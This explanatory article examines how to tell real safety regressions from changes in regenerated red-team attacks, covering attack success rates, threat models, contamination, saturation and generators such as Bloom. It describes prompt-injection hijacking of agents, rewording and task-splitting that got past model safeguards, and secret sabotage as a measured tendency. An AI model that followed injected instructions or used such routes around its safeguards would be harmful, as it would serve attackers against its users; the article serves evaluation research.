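# Telling safety regressions from changes in the attacks when adversarial prompts are regenerated for every evaluation

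## What does an attack success rate measure, and why does regenerating the attacks make it ambiguous?

Red teaming, in AI safety, means attacking an AI model to learn whether someone could get harmful output from it. Human testers still do much of this by hand, but developers now also use software, often another AI model, to write attacks in bulk. They usually summarize a round of testing with the attack success rate (ASR), which is the share of attacks, or of the harmful goals behind them, that succeeded. A lower ASR suggests a safer model. Many teams write new attacks for every evaluation because old ones become less useful as a test. But then the attacks change along with the model, so a higher ASR could mean that the model became less safe or that the attacks became more effective.

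Take a team that red-teams its chatbot every month. The old model scored 12% on last month's attacks. The new model scores 18% on this month's. Both figures are supposed to be the share of harmful goals that the attacks achieved, with one attempt at each goal. Has the model become less safe? Several things could have moved the score, alone or together:

- The target model (the model under test) may really be more willing to help with harmful requests.
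- The attack generator, meaning the program, model or group of people that writes the attacks, may have produced stronger ones or picked easier goals.
- The judge, which decides whether an attack succeeded, may have become stricter, for instance because the team switched to a newer model as grader.
- The counting rule may have changed, say from one attempt at each goal to several.
- It may be chance. Each month's attacks are only a sample, and a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions.

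A safety regression is a real increase in a newer model's tendency to give unsafe responses under a stated threat model, so only a change in the target model would qualify. A threat model specifies the attacker's goals, access, skill and budget, and what counts as success.

We can't say whether safety regressed until the threat model is stated, because a new model can be less safe against one kind of attacker and safer against another. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1, reached directly through the programming interface, gave harmless responses to 94.67% of a set of harmful requests, compared with 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5. On the company's consumer website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, the rates were 99.53% for Fable 5.1 and 98.54% for Opus 5.

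### The parts of a run

An automated run starts from an attack goal, the harmful outcome that the attack is meant to produce, usually written as a plain harmful request. The generator turns the goal into an attack prompt, which is either a single input or a whole conversation. All the prompts from one run of the generator make up a batch. The target model responds to each prompt, the judge marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker, and a counting rule turns the marks into a rate.

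Microsoft's *AI Red Teaming Agent*, a tool for developers who build on the company's cloud, has all of these parts. The goals come from a curated dataset of seed prompts for each category of risk. The tool can disguise a request with any of two dozen "attack strategies", and it includes a language model that Microsoft tuned to play the attacker. Other models score each pair of attack and response. In Anthropic's tests of longer conversations, policy experts instead specify the persona, aims and tactics of a synthetic user, a Claude model writes that user's side, and the grading follows a rubric for each area of risk.

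The generator deserves particular suspicion, since it is often a trained model with versions of its own. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes OpenAI's effort to train an attacker that works as a "drop-in" red teamer against any target, including OpenAI models that did not exist during its training. That is convenient for a team with a new model to test every month. But if the team also retrains the attacker, or gives it new instructions, this month's attacks come from a different source than last month's. (Anthropic names its generator, Claude Opus 4.6, and used the same one for the conversation tests of both Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1, so a reader can at least rule that change out.)

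Changes in the attacks' goals can be even harder to notice. According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), most earlier work on automated red teaming names no goal more specific than getting an undesirable response. The paper instead lists the goals and reports a success rate for each. Without such a list, nobody can check whether this month's attacks had the same goals as last month's.

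Even the denominator of the attack success rate varies. Microsoft's tool divides successful attacks by total attacks, but *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that in research on jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training), the rate is really the share of goals achieved. The two rates can differ widely. Suppose a batch has 100 goals with five attack prompts each, and 60 of the 500 prompts succeed. The share of successful attacks is 12%, but if those successes fall on 40 different goals, the share of goals achieved is 40%.

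### The quantity behind the score

Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. They answer that the comparison is really between the underlying quantities that the rates estimate, called estimands. The new model's score of 18% describes one batch of attacks, one configuration of the model and one judge's verdicts. The conclusion that the new model is less safe is a claim about attacks that nobody ran. The 18% is evidence for that claim in the way that a sample is evidence about a population.

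A threat model fixes the estimand. In Chouldechova and colleagues' formal version it has three components:

- *s*, the success criterion: an ideal rule that settles whether a given response to a given request really is undesirable. It is what an expert would decide after careful study of the policy.
- *D*, a probability distribution over attack goals, which fixes what kinds of harm attackers seek and how often.
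- *C*, the conditions: the attacker's constraints, resources and information, along with anything else that governs how the attacks come about.

For a target model *L*, the estimand α(*L*) is the probability that *L* gives a response that meets criterion *s* when a goal comes from *D* and the attack on it proceeds under *C*. A team can only estimate α from an observed rate, using a real judge in place of *s* and a finite list of requests in place of *D*. A safety regression means that α(new model) is greater than α(old model) with *s*, *D* and *C* the same for both models. The attack generator is part of *C*, so a stronger generator changes the estimand even if every goal stays the same.

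The first of two requirements is what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, which means that the two estimands must be worth comparing. They explain it with a clinical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of patients on standard care. That is at least the right kind of evidence for preferring the new treatment. Now suppose the 65% were measured after two years and the 40% after three. Some patients die in the third year whatever the treatment, so the gap no longer shows that the treatment works. Enrolling more patients would not help, because the problem is what the trial compares, not sampling error. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same mistake in well-known jailbreak research, including a comparison that gave one method 392 attempts at each goal and the other only one.

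Their other requirement, measurement validity, is that each rate accurately measures its own estimand. The judge's verdicts have to match the success criterion, with no more errors on one model's responses than on the other's, and the requests have to represent the intended goals. Chouldechova and colleagues re-read ten requests that an earlier study had filed as forbidden political activity. They found that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, while seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers such requests gets a bad score for ordinary helpfulness. Similarly, if a generator drifts towards milder requests from month to month, the success rate could rise even though the model has produced nothing dangerous.

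*AI Red Teaming Through the Lens of Measurement Theory* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, concluded that attack success rates generally should not be compared "across time, settings, or systems". Taken literally, that would rule out monthly tracking. The 2026 paper instead gives conditions for comparing rates, which is more useful to a team that has to decide about a release. *Application*, a textbook chapter on adversarial testing from Stanford AIMS Lab, turns the conditions into something close to a checklist: the same counting rule, distribution of goals and concept of success, and a judge with equal error rates on both sides of the comparison.

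The 2026 paper also argues that using an identical procedure is neither sufficient nor necessary for a valid comparison. If a developer trains a new model on the benchmark's own questions, rerunning the benchmark gives an invalid comparison even though the test is unchanged. And a study of toxic speech in Canada needs different materials for English and French speakers, but can measure the same concept in both. So a comparison can be valid with new attack prompts or invalid with reused ones.

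### Drawing again, or drawing from somewhere else

Whether this month's 18% can stand beside last month's 12% depends first on how the new batch relates to the old one.

The new batch may be a fresh draw from the same distribution. This is true if the team kept the goals, or drew new ones from the same pool in the same way, and ran the same version of the generator with the same instructions, settings and budget. The wording of the prompts differs, but the attack success rate still estimates the same quantity. Regeneration adds only noise, which a larger batch reduces.

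The new batch of attacks may come from a different distribution than the old one, for example because somebody upgraded the generator, added a category of harm, or removed attacks that had stopped working. The two rates then estimate different quantities. Using more prompts would only measure the difference between them more precisely, and that difference would still combine changes in the model with changes in the attacks.

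It may be impossible to tell a safety regression from a change in the attacks by looking at the success rate alone. Suppose, for example, that the generator writes both simple and elaborate attacks, and the elaborate ones succeed more often.

| | Simple attacks | Elaborate attacks | Overall ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last month, old model | 80% of batch, 6% succeed | 20% of batch, 36% succeed | 12% |
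| This month, new model equally safe, harder batch | 60% of batch, 6% succeed | 40% of batch, 36% succeed | 18% |
| This month, new model less safe, same mix | 80% of batch, 9% succeed | 20% of batch, 54% succeed | 18% |

The new model is exactly as safe as the old one in the middle row, but in the bottom row it fails 1.5 times as often against every kind of attack. In both cases, the dashboard shows a rise from 12% to 18%. An easier batch of attacks could also hide a regression by keeping a less safe model's score at 12%.

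NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) draws a related distinction for ordinary benchmarks. The US standards agency defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the particular questions in a test, and generalized accuracy as performance across the wider universe of similar questions. A team that regenerates its attacks each month can only be trying to measure the equivalent of generalized accuracy, because it doesn't reuse the particular prompts. Estimates of generalized accuracy are more uncertain, because they also depend on which questions happened to be in the test. NIST found pairs of models that differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The universe of similar questions is also a stable thing to measure only if "similar" means the same each month.

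When attacks adapt to the target, two targets receive different prompts by design, so the attacker model, its instructions, its budget and the tasks have to stay constant instead. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an attacker model gets 400 calls to the target, is told which ones the safeguards blocked, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. For the Fable 5.1 report, Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, moved one of its graders to a newer model and settled on eight runs per model. It also reran three earlier models with the new setup. The new model's score and the three rerun scores share a threat model, but the scores from earlier reports were produced under a different one.

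A category's name doesn't reliably show whether its test has changed. In the *GPT-5.5 Instant* system card (the safety report that accompanies a release), the "gore" category used to be called "violence", and OpenAI explains that only the name is new. In the same card, OpenAI merged "hate" and "harassment" into one evaluation, so the "hate" score there covers more than it did before. The older model used for comparison may also have changed. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-5.4 Thinking* card that the comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models and may differ from the figures at launch.

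Anthropic's reports contain a real example similar to the 12% and 18%. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a harmless response rate of 99.38% on plain harmful requests in seven languages. When it released the successor, Claude Sonnet 5, it reported a rate of 97.71% for Sonnet 4.6. The share of unsafe responses had nearly quadrupled, from 0.62% to 2.29%, for a model with the same name. The stated margins of error are around a tenth of a percentage point, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Anthropic attributes such differences to "routine evaluation updates" and does not break them down.

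A new category is probably part of the cause. The test grew from 15 topics to 16, and *Section 8*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model released in between, lists illegal and controlled substances as an addition. Mythos Preview failed on more than a quarter of those requests. But the new category can hardly be the only cause, because Mythos Preview's rate also fell after the addition, from 97.84% in that summary to 95.86% in the Sonnet 5 report.

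Sonnet 5 scored 96.65%, which is 2.73 points below Sonnet 4.6's February score but 1.06 points below Sonnet 4.6's score in the same report as Sonnet 5's. There does seem to be a small regression, but well over half of the apparent drop comes from the change in the test.

It is still reasonable to change the distribution, because attackers change their methods. Anthropic revised one of its conversation tests for Sonnet 5 to keep up with them. If each month's batch faithfully reflects what attackers are doing that month, a rise from 12% to 18% supports the conclusion that the service is more exposed than it was, which may call for action. It doesn't show whether the new model is weaker than the old one, because the old model might also have scored 18% this month, or 25%.

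### Red teaming without a comparison

Much red teaming avoids these difficulties because it doesn't need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt work that serves as an "existence proof", which aims to show that some failure is possible or to find a kind of failure that no one had thought of. One real example is enough for that, so a stronger generator helps, and it doesn't matter that last month's was weaker. The same is true of attacks that a developer collects to train a more robust model, which is one of the purposes of *GPT-Red*. The examples must still be genuine, and automated judges raise false alarms, so Microsoft advises developers to review results before acting on them.

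The outside testing of Fable 5.1 was largely of this kind. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits for known software flaws, and reported 11 candidate breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that in ten of the 11, the testers had split the task into pieces that its policy allows. In four of those ten, they reached a working exploit with the help of a second, less capable model. The exercise gave Anthropic a description of a route around its safeguards, but dividing 11 by 6,500 would not give a useful success rate.

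## Why not use the same attacks every time?

If the team in the monthly example ran the same attack prompts on every model, stronger attacks could not explain a rise from 12% to 18%. If the judge and counting rule also stayed the same, the rise could only have come from the model or from chance.

A fixed set also allows a more sensitive comparison, because the team can check prompt by prompt which results changed. For example, in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 370 harmful requests in English and then in Chinese. The share of unsafe responses rose from 7.6% to 13.5%, with 24 requests going from safe to unsafe and only two going the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 95,000 tries. If the same two rates had come from two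 unrelated lists of 370 requests, chance would produce a gap that large about once in 120 tries. The study compared wordings, but a team that runs two versions of a model on the same prompts gets the same advantage.

Fixed prompts can have very little noise, too. Zhou and colleagues ran the English requests five times each on two models at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output vary least. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated answers differed in wording, but none of the 370 requests changed from safe to unsafe on either model. (At the higher temperatures common in real use, there would be more variation.)

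Finally, a fixed prompt is the most direct check on a repair. Suppose an attack prompt got dangerous instructions out of the March model, and the developer then trained the model to refuse it. Replaying that prompt on the April model shows whether it now refuses, whereas a new batch may contain nothing similar. Software developers similarly keep a test for every bug they have fixed. However, the model may refuse this particular prompt and still have the underlying weakness.

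A fixed set is very good for comparing models on the prompts it contains, but those prompts gradually stop being a fair sample of what attackers could try.

### Prompts that reach the training data

Contamination means that test prompts, or close copies of them, get into the data used to train or tune a model. It can be accidental. According to MLCommons (2026), a nonprofit that runs AI benchmarks, many developers have policies against training on test data but still have difficulty keeping it out of their enormous datasets.

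Overlap with training data varies greatly between tests. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared three sets of harmful prompts with a collection of safety training data. Of 1,000 BeaverTails prompts, 196 overlapped, 185 of them exactly. Only 2 of 520 prompts overlapped for AdvBench, a widely used list of harmful requests, and 3 of 200 for the unsafe part of XSTest. The researchers had the training data, so they could remove the overlapping prompts before scoring. Outsiders can't do that for a commercial model whose training data is secret. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, say that the truthful entry for such a model's contamination status is often "unknown".

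Contamination does different things to a knowledge test and a safety test. On a knowledge test, the model learns the answer and gets credit for a problem that it may be unable to solve. That credit can survive rewording: Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on rephrased test questions raised a fairly small model to GPT-4's level. On a safety test there is hardly any answer to learn, because the right response to nearly every prompt is to refuse. What the model can learn is which wordings to refuse. The refusal is genuine, in that an attacker who pasted in the listed prompt would get nothing. The mistake is to assume that the model would also refuse the same request in other words. (This also suggests that a prompt does more damage in safety-tuning data, where it comes paired with a refusal, than on some web page that the model read.)

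A fixed set of attacks could hide a regression if it leaked into a model's tuning data. Suppose the old model fails on 12% of attack prompts, whether or not they are in the set. The new model's tuning data included a copy of the set, so it fails on only 4% of those prompts, but it fails on 18% of comparable prompts outside the set. A dashboard that tracks only the fixed set would show a large improvement.

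*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) found a gap of this kind in guardrail models, which screen requests before they reach a chatbot. Qwen3Guard-8B, the most accurate of the ten guardrails overall, correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 newly written ones. Young suspects contamination, but many of the new prompts were presented as business or research requests, so they may have been harder. With new prompts, a lower score can reflect harder prompts, an ambiguity that a fixed set avoids.

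### Tuning that nobody intended

A fixed set of attacks can shape a model even if the prompts never enter the training data. Every month, developers look at the failures, write similar examples for the next round of safety training, and choose the candidate version that scores best. These steps are sensible, but after a year the developers have, in effect, selected a model for doing well on those particular prompts.

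Public safety tests are easy to overfit because many of their prompts are so similar. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) found that over 45% of the prompts in AdvBench are nearly identical to another prompt in the set. Removing near-duplicates at a somewhat looser threshold left 207 of the 520 prompts. The paper also found that the prompts rely on openly alarming phrases that real attackers would seldom use, so a model could score well by reacting to those phrases without recognizing the harmful aim.

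To see how much the phrases mattered, Golchin and Wetter used a language model to rewrite each request without them while keeping its aim. They then tested ten models on the original and reworded versions, with one attempt at each request.

| Test set | Requests | Mean ASR, original wording | Mean ASR, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 207 | 3.86% | 87.54% |
| HarmBench | 200 | 10.55% | 79.10% |
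| StrongREJECT | 288 | 3.54% | 88.06% |

The rewriting changed the setting of some requests as well as their vocabulary, and the judge applied a different rubric to the responses. I still wouldn't expect the changes in setting and rubric to account for most of a rise from 4% to 88%, and a low score on the original prompts is clearly poor evidence about the reworded ones. The experiment didn't examine the models' training data, so it doesn't show why they depended so much on wording.

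Milder rewording has much smaller effects. Zhou and colleagues sent five models the same requests as listed, paraphrased, in Chinese, in a mixture of English and Chinese, and as indirect questions. The average rate of unsafe responses was between 8% and 13% in every version. But depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests that got a safe response as listed got an unsafe one in at least one other version. The averages stayed steady because other requests changed from unsafe to safe. So testing only the listed wording can give a reasonable average for ordinary phrasings but miss many of the requests on which a model fails.

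Defenses can also overfit to a fixed set of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (malicious instructions planted in material that a model reads). Most had near-zero reported attack success rates in their original evaluations, which used either fixed collections of known attacks or weak automated ones. The researchers tested them with adaptive attacks, which change in response to the target's answers, and with a competition among more than 500 human attackers. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. One defense, MetaSecAlign, trains a model to resist injections. In AgentDojo, an open-source test for AI agents, the fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time and an adaptive attack succeeded 96% of the time.

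The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand to make sure they hadn't merely fooled the scoring system. They blame small fixed datasets, which make overfitting likely. However, they chose an attack to suit each defense and put no tight limit on computing power, so the 96% doesn't predict how often an ordinary attacker would succeed. It does show that a developer who added this defense and saw the fixed-set score drop to 2% would have learned very little about how well it resists determined attackers.

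### Scores stuck near zero

A test saturates when nearly every model gets the best possible score. In Golchin and Wetter's experiment, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had an attack success rate of 0% on the original AdvBench requests. On the reworded requests, the rates were 81% for GPT-4o and 96% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. If these had been two versions of one model, the original requests would not have shown the difference between them.

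A saturated set can still catch a severe regression, because a model that has lost most of its safety training will fail even on easy prompts. But a somewhat weaker model may still refuse all of them, and adding more prompts of the same kind helps little because it would refuse those too. Very strong attacks can also hide a regression. If 96% already succeed, the success rate against a weaker model can be at most 4 percentage points higher.

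A score of zero may also mean that the test is broken. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a study of harmful requests in encoded form, lists the defects in its own testing procedure, including six that made models look safer than they were. For example, the judge counted a response that just repeated the prompt as a refusal. Such bugs can go unnoticed for a long time because nobody has a reason to look for them when the result is good.

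The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B refused 99% of the harmful encoded requests. This result is equally consistent with the model recognizing harm through the encoding and with it refusing anything encoded. Only testing harmless requests in the same encoding can distinguish the two. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) raise a similar possibility in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* for a few models that gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. Any team with a fixed set can add harmless prompts that resemble the attacks. If refusals of those prompts rise, an improved safety score may be partly superficial.

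### Attacks that have gone out of date

A fixed set of attacks keeps methods that attackers have dropped because they no longer work. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in computer security, in which researchers kept using intrusion-detection datasets from the early 1990s for over a decade, although the data was obsolete within two years.

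The clearest example for AI agents comes from *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). First published in January 2025, it describes tests of agents built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In each test, the agent worked on a legitimate task, such as handling a user's email, and came across data containing instructions to do something harmful instead. The attack succeeded if the agent carried out the harmful task.

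This version of Sonnet resisted the previously tested attacks much better than its predecessor. CAISI then worked with red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for the new version. They developed the attacks on a random selection of user tasks from AgentDojo's simulated workspace and measured success on other tasks they had set aside. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. Because the new attacks were tested on different tasks, they can't have succeeded merely by fitting the examples used to develop them. They also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which simulate travel booking, banking and Slack messaging.

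The 11% and 81% figures describe the same model, so the increase is not a safety regression. The 11% figure, from the old attacks, badly understated how vulnerable the upgraded Sonnet was to an attacker who had studied it. The figures also don't show that the upgrade failed to make Sonnet safer, because only the upgraded version was tested, and the new attacks might have worked just as well, or better, on its predecessor. If an upgrade blocks familiar attacks but opens a weakness to newer ones, testing with only the familiar attacks will show just the improvement.

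Attacks collected from weaker models are especially likely to become useless. Gray Swan, a security company, took 2,679 successful attacks from a competition and retested them on all 13 models in the competition. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models, but attacks that had broken weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. As a developer's models improve, attacks saved from earlier versions will therefore become less useful for testing new ones.

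### Private prompts and replacement prompts

Keeping the test prompts secret prevents only the first of the five kinds of contamination that Angulo and colleagues distinguish: leaks through the test items, the documents behind them, later events that reveal the answers, familiar patterns in the items, and answers that the model finds during the test. For refusal tests, familiar patterns are probably the most important of the other four, since a model can learn to refuse a style of prompt without having seen any prompt in the test.

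Prompts are also hard to keep secret, because somebody has to send them to the model. If the model runs on its developer's servers, the tester normally has to trust the developer not to keep the prompts. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a way around this that Google tried in August 2026 with MLCommons and other partners. They ran a Gemini Flash Lite model on the test prompts inside a cryptographically protected environment, where Google couldn't see the prompts and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights. This hides the prompts from the developer but doesn't keep them difficult or up to date. It also makes failures harder to fix, since a developer usually needs to see a failure to fix it, and a prompt the developer has seen is no longer secret.

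MLCommons tries to serve both purposes in AILuminate, its safety benchmark for chatbots, by dividing the prompts. Version 1.0 has 24,000 human-written prompts covering 12 categories of hazard. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons split them into a public practice test and a hidden official test. Developers can study the practice prompts and use them while training a model. MLCommons designed the two sets to cover the hazards in statistically equivalent ways, so a model that does much better on the practice test than on the official one has probably been fitted to the practice prompts.

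But that check can miss a model that has learned the suppliers' general style. The same suppliers produced both halves to the same specifications, so such a model should improve on both. There is also an online practice test, which uses the private judge and a random selection of about half the full prompt set, according to MLCommons' *Technical Users*. A developer who ran it repeatedly and kept the best-scoring version could end up tuning to hidden prompts without reading any of them. The benchmark also tests only single exchanges, according to *AILuminate* (2025), so it leaves out harms that emerge over a longer conversation.

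Replacing prompts deals more directly with saturation and age. In April 2026, MLCommons announced a system for replacing AILuminate's prompts, to be built in stages. It will retire prompts when they measurably stop distinguishing between models or when nearly every model passes them, rather than on fixed dates. Reserve prompts will take their place, and the system will check after each change that the set still has a good balance of hazards and difficulty. MLCommons cites an assessment of 26 AI benchmarks in which the median score for longevity was 5 out of 100 and AILuminate scored 75.

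Replacing prompts on a fixed schedule would be simpler, but it could discard prompts that still work and keep others for months after they stop working. If the team instead replaces prompts based on measurements and retires every prompt that the current model passes, the attack success rate will rise even though the model hasn't changed. Balancing the difficulty of old and new prompts should reduce this effect, but a team can only measure difficulty by running prompts on models, and a prompt that is hard for one model may be easy for the next.

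Each replacement also gives up part of the prompt-by-prompt comparison that made the fixed set attractive. Abdelnabi and colleagues compare a good security benchmark to a consumer price index with a changing basket of goods. They suggest keeping a stable set of tasks for comparisons over time and adding a live set drawn from recent threats. The monthly team could include every failure it has repaired in the stable set and use newly generated attacks to look for weaknesses that the old prompts miss. The stable set will still become outdated, and a rise in attack success on the live set alone could reflect either a safety regression or a change in the attacks.

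## How are attacks regenerated, and what makes one batch harder than another?

Teams regenerate attacks in different ways, from filling in templates with a script to hiring people to write them. The method affects how much one batch differs from the next and how much of that difference the team can control.

One way to control regeneration is through the random seed, a number that determines a program's random choices. If the program and its inputs stay the same, the same seed produces the same choices. Ideally, a team that wants new attacks of the same kind would change only the seed. That is possible with the simplest generators, but the seed controls much less in others.

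### Six kinds of generator

The simplest generator is a script that picks an attack goal from one list and a template from another, and joins them. If the lists stay the same, the random seed determines the whole batch. But the prompts are repetitive, so a model can easily learn to refuse the templates.

A language model can instead rewrite each goal or old prompt in new words. *ArenaBencher* (2025), a system for refreshing benchmarks, instructs the model to write new queries of "similar difficulty level", but the instruction doesn't guarantee that result. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a safety benchmark that regenerates its own prompts, gives the writing model a random persona for each prompt. A larger model criticizes the draft, and the writing model revises it. A seed can fix which goals and personas are chosen, but it fixes the wording only if the team also controls the model's sampling. Setting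 the temperature to 0 may not keep the wording fixed. *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, ran the same model twice on 980 tasks at temperature 0, and 113 tasks changed between pass and fail.

In adaptive search, an attacker model writes a prompt, sees the target's response and a judge's grade, and tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts. Some versions explore several lines of attack at once and drop the weakest. Here a seed fixes at most the opening prompt, because later prompts depend on the target's responses.

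Some teams train the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for successful attacks. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, which trains a small attacker and a defender in turn. One seed affects the training and another affects the attacks the trained attacker writes. Saving the trained attacker is more useful than recording either seed, because retraining could easily produce an attacker of different strength.

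To generate multi-turn scenarios, a model usually writes a situation first. A model then acts it out with the target, playing the user and often making up the results of the target's tool calls. A seed can fix which scenarios the team uses but not how a long conversation develops. *Agentic Security* (2026), a survey of AI systems that look for software flaws, explains why long runs rarely repeat. If a run contains *L* random decisions, and each has a probability of at most κ of coming out the same way again, then the probability that two independent runs match throughout is at most κ^*L*. With κ = 0.99 and 200 decisions, that upper limit is about 13%.

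Human red teaming cannot be rerun from a fixed seed. Evaluators can keep the instructions, goals, hours and pay the same, but returning red teamers remember what worked in the first round, and new ones bring different skills.

### Repeating a run with nothing changed

Even if the team keeps every setting the same, the score will vary. The researchers behind *AMT-X* (2026) ran the same multi-turn generator three times against the same six models, with 42 attacks each time. The rates of full success were 66.7%, 69.0% and 78.6%. A team that saw the first and last of these in consecutive months might well suspect a regression. (The paper takes its detailed breakdowns from the third run, the highest, so they probably overstate how well the attacks usually work.)

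*Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports a similar check, with three runs for each of six combinations of model and scenario. The standard deviation of the success rate ranged from 0 to 11.5 percentage points and averaged 7.1. The pattern of the figures suggests each run covered ten tasks or fewer, so larger batches should vary less.

A success rate can still be meaningful when attacks differ greatly from run to run. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes language models repeatedly attacking the same vulnerable software. GPT-4o-mini took 98 different paths in 100 runs and fully succeeded in 56% of those runs, while Gemini Flash-Lite fully succeeded in 85% of its runs. Since the software didn't change, the 29-point gap came from the choice of attacker.

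### Bloom: steady scores from a fixed configuration

Anthropic's Bloom, an open-source tool released in December 2025, shows how steady a generator's results can be and how much they depend on the models it uses. Bloom mostly measures tendencies such as encouraging a user's delusions or secretly sabotaging a task, but it generates tests much as an attack generator does. According to Anthropic, early users have also applied it to jailbreaks.

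Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, explain how it works. A run starts from what they call a seed, which in this case is a configuration file and not a random number. The file describes the behavior to measure and can include example transcripts. It also sets which model does each job, how long the conversations last, whether the target has tools, and how varied the scenarios should be. Bloom then goes through four stages:

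1. Understanding: a model reads the description and examples, and writes a detailed account of what the test should measure.
2. Ideation: a model writes the scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and a system prompt for the target.
3. Rollout: a model acts out each scenario with the target until it elicits the behavior or reaches the turn limit.
4. Judgment: a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for how strongly the target showed the behavior, and another model call summarizes the whole suite.

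The same configuration file produces different scenarios each time. Gupta and colleagues tested how much this matters on 16 models and four behaviors. For every combination of model and behavior, they generated three suites of 100 rollouts and calculated the share of rollouts in each suite that scored at least 7. Claude Opus 4.1 generated and judged all the suites. The standard deviations across the three suites were mostly small, so newly written scenarios can give a stable score if the configuration doesn't change.

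How stable the scores are depends on the scenarios, though. When Gupta and colleagues ran each of 50 scenarios five times, scenarios that almost always or almost never elicited the behavior scored consistently. Scores for the scenarios in between varied much more, because small differences in the conversation could change the outcome. A batch with many borderline scenarios will therefore give noisier results than a batch of the same size with few.

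### Bloom: large shifts from a new model or new instructions

To study the ideation stage, Gupta and colleagues had Bloom write sets of 100 scenarios for a test of political bias, changing one setting at a time. Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. Nearly all of GPT-5's questions were politically neutral, but Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. Giving Opus 4.1 web search and suggesting the two main US parties' websites made its questions mostly neutral and about policy. Adding two example questions, one from each side of politics, made the new questions more partisan in both directions.

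The spread of topics hardly changed in any of these experiments. A team that checked only whether this month's batch covered the same topics as last month's would have missed the shift. (Gupta and colleagues are inconsistent about the effect of reasoning effort. Their main text reports no meaningful effect on the scenarios, but their appendix reports that turning reasoning off produced an almost perfect political balance.)

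The rollout stage can affect the score even more directly. In one experiment, Opus 4.1 wrote a single set of scenarios, four different models acted them out, and Opus 4.1 judged the results. For one trait, "increasing pep" (becoming more cheerful during a conversation), the test compared an ordinary model with a copy whose system prompt told it to behave this way. The two models' average scores differed by only about 1 point on the 10-point scale when GPT-5 acted out the scenarios, compared with about 6 points for the other rollout models.

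If a team tracking the peppy model had switched its rollout model to GPT-5 between two months, the trait would have seemed to fade even though the target hadn't changed. Running each month's evaluation three times wouldn't have revealed the mistake, because each month's repeats would have given similar results.

Comparing several models in the same run gives some protection against mistaking a change in the attacks for a safety regression. Gupta and colleagues measured how strongly four Claude models favored their own work when acting as judges, and varied Bloom's settings to see whether the models' order changed. Agreement between the rankings, measured by Kendall's W from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.66 across different numbers of examples and 0.63 across conversation lengths, but only 0.38 across levels of reasoning effort for the model running the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the least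 biased in nearly every configuration. Anthropic's announcement describes the rankings as "largely consistent", which is fair for first place but not for the other three places.

A team can remove one source of drift by saving the scenarios and testing each new target on them. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom*, a newer implementation, stores scenarios as text files and replaces them only when the user asks. The model that acts them out still generates its turns during each run, so the team must also keep that model and its settings the same. For tests with a single exchange, the original Bloom can also send every target exactly the same words.

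### How much a stronger attacker adds

Bloom's experiments show that a new generating model can change the score, but they don't show how large a change to expect. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, estimated the size of this effect from more than 600 pairings of attacker and target. They used four automated attack methods and 50 attack goals, and counted a goal as achieved if any of up to 25 attempts succeeded. For each pairing, they took the result of the most successful method.

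More capable attackers succeeded more often, and more capable targets were usually harder to attack. What best predicted success was the gap between the two. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability by accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and defined the gap as

δ = logit(attacker's accuracy) − logit(target's accuracy), where logit(*p*) = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

For each target, they fitted a straight line relating δ to the logit of the attack success rate, which makes the success rate itself an S-shaped curve. The median line across targets was

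logit(ASR) = 1.73δ − 0.79.

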